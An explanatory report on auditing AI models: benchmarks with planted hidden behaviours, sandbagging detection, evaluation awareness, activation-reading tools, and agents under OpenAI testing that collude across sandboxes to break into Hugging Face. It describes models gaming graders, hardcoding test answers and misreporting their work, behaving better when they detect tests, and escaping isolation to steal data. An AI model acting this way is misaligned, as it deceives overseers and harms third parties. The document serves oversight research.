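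An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the new models. It needed less access than the probes, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only runs where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

A probe similar to the one in the game scored only 0.52. But when Cooney and colleagues compared a random lie with a random honest answer, the probe gave the lie the higher score about 75 percent of the time. The activations contained some information about lying, but the researchers had set the alarm threshold using ordinary conversations, and it was wrong for these models. The blue team had run into a similar problem with Maple.

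*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (August 2026) tries to explain how sandbagging works inside a network. It argues that auditors could use such an explanation to bring out abilities a model is withholding, but warns that a malicious developer could use it to train sandbagging that resists auditors.

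## AuditBench: black-box and white-box tools compared

The blue team in the sandbagging game had full access to five models and still misjudged most of them, but that was one small experiment. In 2026, researchers ran larger comparisons, in which AI agents used black-box and white-box tools to investigate dozens or hundreds of models with planted behaviours. The results are relevant to a dispute about access that had begun by 2024.

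### Two positions from 2024

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because it makes it harder to find attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. An evaluator who has gradients can calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, instead of relying on trial and error. Researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

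They also argued that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but not that it is absent. An auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' political views can only try examples with black-box access. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether a classifier can predict from the model's activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But this test may rarely be reassuring, because the activations will usually encode views the user has just expressed, whether or not those views affect the model's answers.

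Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated black-box access as the minimum that every auditor needs. They pointed out that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only these can't tell how the finished model behaves. A black-box test shows the behaviour that users will meet. It also works on any architecture, so a regulator can use the same test on different companies' systems and after a developer changes the model. Cen and Alur compared black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

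Cen and Alur acknowledged that black-box audits can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need further access. The two positions are therefore compatible, since one describes a minimum and the other is that the minimum is not enough. But Cen and Alur went too far in claiming that a black-box audit's results are guaranteed to match how an AI system would behave in practice. A system can behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software recognised a laboratory test and kept emissions within the legal limit.

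Neither paper measured how much an evaluator gains from white-box tools.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing black-box and white-box tools, made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

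The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents that described fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

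When the researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behaviour, they found that some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The cause was a fault in the training data for the models that had received the stronger training, where an average of 11.2 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

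### The investigator and its tools

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation and set that model's system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had an extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each configuration, for about 11,600 runs.

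Five of the tools were white-box:

- An activation oracle is a separate language model that researchers have trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- A sparse autoencoder, as in the sandbagging game, gives a list of active features, here with labels such as "AI regulation".
- The logit lens takes activations from partway through the network and converts them directly into words, which shows what the model was leaning towards saying at that point.
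- Steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations while the model answers. One steering tool pushed the model towards honesty and another towards confession.

All but one of the black-box tools changed how the investigator prompted the model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also had a version in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the responses. The remaining black-box tool gave the investigator 50 transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program.

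### What the investigator found

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
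| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

The four white-box tools other than honesty steering found the behaviour in about 38 or 39 percent of runs, calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for the white-box tools. That is slightly better than chat alone but far below the best black-box tools.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools | Success with text completion and helper |
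|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point | About 31%, averaged with the row below |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | About 31%, averaged with the row above |

The 31 percent follows from the other figures, because each group has 14 models and the overall success rate was 58.0 percent. Nearly all of the best tool's advantage therefore came from the models trained on documents. When such a model continues plain text, it tends to produce text like its training documents, which describe the hidden behaviour. Few real models will have been trained on 40,000 documents about their own hidden flaw. The hardest group was the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than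 2.1 points.

More runs on the same models would add little evidence about how well these figures apply to other models. Each configuration had 896 runs, so the standard error for ordinary chat would be 1.6 points if the runs were independent. But runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the standard error would be 6.4 points. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than these standard errors suggest, because all the tools were tested on the same models. A different mix of training methods could still change the ranking.

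For some behaviours, a white-box tool made a large difference. One document-trained model opposed AI regulation and had the milder training. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by pointing the investigator towards AI policy, and the activation oracle raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15.

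No white-box tool helped the investigator discover that one model flattered Anthropic's researchers. With a helper and user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, the investigator found this in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. Both versions had received the milder training. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then asked the same questions while posing as an employee of different AI companies and saw the favouritism.

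### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

Other tools misdirected the investigator. Models under honesty steering often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time pursuing them. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model only about a third as many questions of its own. Petri helped it find the model that defers to users, which it found in 17 of 64 runs without Petri and 41 with it, but the model that puts animal welfare above its users' requests went from being found in 60 of 64 runs to 37.

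The investigator also struggled to turn evidence into the right guess. One model wrote programs that passed the tests for an impossible task by hardcoding the expected answers, then presented them as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder found features closely related to this behaviour, about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. It made a similar mistake with black-box evidence when it mistook Petri's description of a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic for a description of sycophancy.

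Access therefore helps an evaluator only to the extent that the available tools and their users can extract information with it. The gap may narrow as agents improve, and a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might already have made better use of the same evidence.

### What the helper model contributed

Without a helper, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than ordinary chat. The 17 to 23 points they gained came from the helper, which ran many varied prompts at once. This worked because the hidden behaviours appear in the models' answers when the models are asked the right question.

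Three of the white-box tools (the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle) had no helper to choose new prompts. They always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, whatever the investigator suspected. A model's activations may contain little about AI regulation while it is answering a question about its goals. AuditBench did not test a white-box tool with such a helper, so it compares particular tools and can't show which level of access is more useful in general.

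The best tools also needed slightly more access than a typical customer has. Most AI companies' programming interfaces offer something similar to the investigator's ordinary chat. User sampling and text completion require control over the hidden markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. Both count as black-box access, but companies that offer only ordinary chat don't allow them.

### When models explain themselves and when they don't

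A white-box tool can appear useful because it draws an evaluator's attention to something the model's answers had already revealed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark in *Pando* to separate this effect from the benefit of information that only the model's internals provide.

The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to planted rules. One model, for example, reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it based on one to four of them. Some models were also trained to explain their true rule, some were trained to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and some were not trained to give explanations. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the model's explanations or the output of a white-box tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

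Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what a white-box tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the amount of information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision beyond what the evaluator already knows from the model's answers and explanations. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 5 percentage points. This limit applies to an evaluator who makes the best possible use of the evidence. An ordinary evaluator may gain more, because the tool can help them notice something they had overlooked.

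The table shows how often the agent predicted the decisions correctly.

| What the agent saw | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
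| Decisions and sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when its answers were truthful, but made results worse when they were not. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped in every case. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

The difference seems to come from what the tools measure. Each tool scored the facts about a car. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56 percent of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but only about 2 percent in the logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, such as the car's colour, regardless of whether the model used it.

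When the agent had only three decisions to study, from a model that gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points. The advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. In this setting, white-box access partly replaced additional tests, much as output probabilities can replace repeated questions. Enough well-chosen decisions would reveal the rule without access to the model's internals.

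### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used access to the weights to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. They trained it on a large collection of models with known planted behaviours, all built from the same original model, and it made each of them describe its own behaviour. An evaluator can then attach the adapter to a new model built from the same original and ask the model what it has learned. This requires access to the new model's weights, but the evidence it produces is ordinary text.

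An investigator with the adapter found the hidden behaviour in 59 percent of its runs on AuditBench, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool and 44 percent with the best white-box tool. These baselines don't match the corrected AuditBench results, in which the best black-box tool reached 58 percent, so the adapter may have little or no lead.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried a version of the adapter on the two sandbagging models from the AI Security Institute's game. The models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33 percent of their responses, compared with 15.8 percent for similar AuditBench models, which weren't sandbagging. This difference is some evidence, but it is too weak for an evaluator to conclude that a model is sandbagging. The responses also didn't correctly describe what the two models were doing.

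The adapter also worked less well on behaviours that the original model already had. In a test with two AuditBench behaviours, the models described them in 22 and 26 percent of responses when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but in only 8 and 10 percent when they were present from the start. This matters for an evaluator examining a developer's new model with no earlier version to use as the original.

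Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without the adapter, but it never reported that their aim was to get high scores.

### How the test models affect the comparison

All these comparisons use models that researchers altered for the purpose. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the training method can affect which tools appear to work. They retrained 80 of Pando's car-buying models with a gentler method. The original models had scored only 86 percent as high as the unaltered model on the quality of ordinary conversation, and 47 percent as high on the naturalness of their written reasoning. The more a model's general abilities recovered after retraining, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. Damage from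 training may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando, although the researchers found only a correlation.

A later, more realistic set of models was built to have biases in medical decisions. Some were too ready to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 of these models. Sparse autoencoders, honesty steering and a method related to the logit lens all helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

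Black-box auditing worked best on the models that often mentioned the bias in their chain of thought. How often a model did so correlated at 0.79 with how well the agent identified the bias. Wang and colleagues trained the models to choose the biased answers but did not train their reasoning, so none had learned to hide the bias. A model that had learned to hide it would be harder to audit this way, as the false explanations in Pando suggest.

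### Behaviour that does not appear in the answers

Using 50 scenarios designed to bring out the hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every AuditBench model showed its behaviour in its answers. The behaviours could therefore be detected with black-box tools. The narrow training may have made them easier than usual to find in the activations, which would make the white-box tools' modest results more disappointing.

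Unlike AuditBench, the sandbagging game was about how well a model like Cedar could have done, which the model's ordinary answers did not show. AuditBench includes no sandbagging, and no model whose answers remain normal in every test.

Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often each tool would lead an investigator to report one in a model that has none. An evaluator of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In AuditBench, the investigator could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty as long as the tenth was right.

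These results don't refute Casper and colleagues, who based much of their case on gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. None of AuditBench's 13 configurations included either. In the other experiments, the most helpful white-box methods were relevance patching, which uses gradients, and the introspection adapter, which requires training. But an evaluator with white-box access can also use every black-box tool, and starting with those would have been better on most of AuditBench's models.

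## Models that recognise they are being tested

Every AuditBench model showed its hidden behaviour when an investigator asked the right question. A model might keep such behaviour hidden if it recognised that the question was part of a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model's output mentions it.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, gives an example. The model played a shopping assistant on an illegal online marketplace, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. But when researchers converted its activations into text, the text described a safety evaluation. The refusal therefore doesn't show what the model would have done with a real customer.

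### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A claim that a model has evaluation awareness may mean that it can tell tests from real use, that it says it is being tested, or that it behaves differently as a result. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

| Claim | How an evaluator can check it | Access needed |
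|---|---|---|
| The model can tell a test from real use | Ask it afterwards, or look for signs in its activations | Black-box to ask; grey-box or white-box to read activations |
| It says so | Read its answers and its chain of thought | Black-box, if the developer provides the raw chain of thought |
| It behaves differently as a result | Change what the model recognises and see whether its behaviour changes | Black-box to change the prompt; control over the reasoning text to edit it; white-box to steer |

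Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised the test is easy but can mislead, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The model may put together clues it had not combined while answering, and a deceptive model may lie.

Stated awareness is easier to find, and it is no longer limited to US models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Neo Research, the laboratory behind the finding, also found that Kimi K2.6 could recognise tests.

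### Editing o3's reasoning

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment that addressed the third claim. The researchers removed passages about being tested from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model, or inserted such passages, and compared how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

| Change to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
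|---|---|---|
| Remove reasoning about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert reasoning about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

In both results, o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. The two starting rates are very different, so each change is meaningful only relative to its own starting rate. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which gives these figures, does not explain the difference. The insertions may have begun from runs in which o3 had not mentioned a test, since their starting rate of 24.5 percent is almost the same as the rate after removal. In that case, inserting the idea had only about half the effect of removing it, 5.9 points compared with 11.

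Editing the reasoning within the same scenarios gives stronger evidence than comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't, because the most obviously artificial scenarios might also offer the least reason to misbehave. But an edit can remove more than the researchers intend, for example if the passage about a test also contained a reminder of the rules. And o3 may still have recognised the test after its reasoning stopped mentioning it, so the experiment shows the effect of the written reasoning and not necessarily of recognition itself.

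For this, the researchers had to edit o3's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but they did not need its activations or weights. Apollo Research uses the result to argue that outside evaluators should get the same access as a developer's own evaluators. It also says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box evaluation. An experiment on one model can't establish that, though assuming it may be a sensible precaution.

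### What the chain of thought leaves out

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's stated and unstated awareness of being tested using automated audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model in difficult simulated situations. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. For each of the model's turns, it then examined the text and a description of the activations just before the response began.

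Anthropic found no evaluation awareness in 83.0 percent of these turns, some form of it in 7.6 percent, and ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent. Apollo Research reports that the awareness was unstated in 6.5 percent of turns and stated in 0.8 percent. The remaining 0.3 percent were probably turns where both the text and the activations showed it. If so, someone who read only the text would have found awareness in about 1.1 percent of turns, or one in seven of those where Anthropic found it.

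To check for false alarms, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming tool. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs that the model was aware of being tested, and the model never stated it. Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, which would resemble the audits more closely.

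Anthropic also found unstated reasoning about grading in the model's training records. The instructions for one task prohibited macros, a kind of small script. Mythos Preview used them anyway and added a variable to its program to claim that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written reasoning did not mention one. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

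Earlier experiments showed that the chain of thought is incomplete. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites work in which models followed a biased hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and other work in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it. The written reasoning sometimes affects what a model does, as the edits to o3's reasoning showed. If a model writes that it is being tested, that is therefore good evidence that it has recognised the test, but the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that it hasn't.

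### Turning activations into text

The descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models that Anthropic's researchers train together. Both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the method works:

1. The researchers record the model's activations at one layer while it processes a token, which is a word or part of a word. This gives a long list of numbers, h.
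2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and predicts the original numbers. Its prediction is ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate predictions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its predictions more accurate.

The researchers measure success with the fraction of variance explained:

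FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 percent of the error from always outputting the average.

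This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. An untrained verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

A text description of a model's activations can describe something that affects the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

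### Signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in a transcript by choosing 50 random tokens from the model's responses and having the verbaliser describe the activations at each. They then used a language model to check whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

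Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 16 percent of cases in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files. The model never wrote that it was in a test. The paper's method also found awareness of testing on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1 percent of conversations from real use of Claude's website.

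The 16 percent is a share of whole transcripts, while the 6.5 percent for Mythos Preview is a share of single turns, so the two figures don't show which model was more aware. The transcript figure also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each sampled token had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts, and sampling 500 would wrongly flag about 39 percent.

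The method can also miss awareness. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. The model expressed awareness of the test in its own text more often than the autoencoder detected it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens often missed the passage about a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare tests or conditions, not as estimates of how often a model believes it is in a test.

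### How far to trust the text

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be false even when the activations are reconstructed accurately from it. For example, a description could mention apologetic words and then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the apologetic words are enough for the reconstructor to recover the activations, the added explanation could be false without lowering the score.

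Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training did not make these claims less common. Deleting true claims from the descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. These checks compare the description with a text that people can read, and nobody has a similar record of what a model believes.

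The researchers tested their measure of awareness indirectly. It was higher on tests than in real use, it rose and fell when they steered the model towards or away from recognising a test, and it tended to fall when they made test questions more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same results. For example, one description from SWE-bench Verified included a statement that a task fitted the benchmark's format. A model could represent that format without concluding anything about who will read its answer.

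It may not matter much to an evaluator whether the representation amounts to a belief. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, artificial tests will give misleading results either way. But to know whether results are misleading, an evaluator needs evidence about behaviour, and the autoencoders provide less of this.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify facts such as an essay author's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model could not report directly.

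Bazzani and Mossing also gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and checked whether the descriptions showed that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Improved versions of the autoencoder and longer training did not help much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. In earlier work they cite, several methods that read activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

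Some errors are easier to reduce. Bazzani and Mossing found that briefly rewarding the autoencoder for claims that another model could verify made its descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

### Steering against awareness

Anthropic used steering to try to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. An automated pipeline generated pairs of prompts, one in which an agent recognised that it was in a test and one in which it did not. The researchers subtracted the activations for one set from those for the other to find a direction associated with recognition, then pushed the model's activations away from that direction during an audit. They also used directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed.

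*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the model's system card reporting that this steering modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Results were similar for an early version of Mythos Preview, where the largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

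Changing a model's activations in any direction might make it behave worse, so the researchers also steered with unrelated directions, including one derived from sentences about a train arriving or leaving. The unrelated directions had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance. This makes general disruption a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the direction for recognising tests represents only test recognition.

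The system card for Opus 4.6 suggests another explanation. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, including by real users. Steering would then remove a protection the model normally has, and the original test results would not be too optimistic. Researchers could check this by applying the same steering to real misuse attempts. If cooperation rose just as much, the direction would probably represent suspicion in general.

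Steering also doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic chose the steering strength because anything stronger would have made the model's output strange, and there is no reason to expect that strength to reduce the model's awareness of being tested to exactly the level it would have in real use.

### Newer Claude models

Anthropic's later system cards continue to report evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 and said the model did not always state it. Anthropic also found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. The measurements don't always agree. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 stated awareness more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, but data from the auditing program Petri suggested the opposite, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

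Anthropic has since introduced a measure that tries to connect awareness to behaviour. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and another model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence links awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

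| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. A score of 6 means that a judge found a plausible connection. It doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently if it had not recognised the test. Bazzani and Mossing's results are a further reason for caution, because they suggest that activations may say little about what a model would otherwise have done.

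Awareness of being tested may also leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Mythos Preview showed especially high rates of unstated awareness in certain scenarios, including some in which it faced being shut down. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others.

### More tests and different tests

The effect of awareness on a test result depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate a when it thinks it is in a test and at rate u when it doesn't. It thinks so in a share q of test runs and a share r of real uses. The rate of misbehaviour is then qa + (1 − q)u in tests and ra + (1 − r)u in use. Subtracting one from the other gives:

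bias = (q − r)(a − u)

The bias given by this formula does not depend on the number of tests. It is zero if the model thinks it is in a test as often during real use as during testing, or if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks so. The formula assumes that the tests otherwise resemble real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 25 percent of the time when it doesn't. It recognises 80 percent of ordinary tests and 30 percent of more realistic ones, and it mistakes 5 percent of real uses for tests. It would then misbehave in 9 percent of ordinary tests, 19 percent of the more realistic ones, and 24 percent of real uses.

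| Tests | Expected rate of misbehaviour | 95% interval around that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tests | 9% | 3.4% to 14.6% |
| 10,000 ordinary tests | 9% | 8.4% to 9.6% |
| 100 more realistic tests | 19% | 11.3% to 26.7% |

An evaluator would learn more from 100 realistic tests than from 10,000 ordinary ones, just as a few road tests revealed more about the emissions of Volkswagen's cars than repeated laboratory tests could have.

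The evaluator might instead try to correct the ordinary tests by discarding every run in which the model states that it is being tested. If the model said so whenever it recognised the test, the remaining runs would give a rate of 25 percent, close to the true 24. If it said so only one time in seven, roughly the proportion in the Mythos Preview audits, the remaining runs would give 9.5 percent.

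An evaluator can make tests more realistic without white-box access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by asking Claude to rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. In all eleven evaluations, the autoencoder detected signs that the model knew it was being tested no more often after the rewrite than before, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Access to activations helped the researchers check whether the rewriting had worked.

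A black-box experiment can also estimate how much behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered one task, and the author calls it very tentative. It shows how the models responded when told in the prompt that they were being tested, and they may respond differently when they infer this themselves.

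peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat. It cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, and almost never on most tasks, while Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 percent of the time. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws. One such task is weak evidence about how often it cheats, but running the same traps more times would not have revealed this.

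OpenAI found that awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI published in November. Hsu and Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test with how well they did so in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

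In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the cases from real use. Their success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognised it as a test. Models that correctly inferred that they should heed the warning succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. The researchers did not control what the models inferred, so these groups may differ in other ways.

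OpenAI now argues for making tests as realistic as possible and combining them with monitoring of real use and searches for failures by AI agents, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). As models improve, they can come to recognise realistic tests. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model can detect even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Records of real use avoid that problem, but Hsu and Arnesen could match them to the tests only approximately, and an outside evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to repeat the comparison.

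## The Hugging Face incident and what tests of one model could not show

The evaluations described so far examined models one at a time. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found a way to communicate with each other and worked together. Explaining the break-in therefore required looking at the group, the test and OpenAI's monitoring as well as the model.

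Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, wrote the METR report.

### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

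From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. But all the agents installed software through the same internal service, and on 8 July some began using it to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained access to parts of the production systems and downloaded private data.

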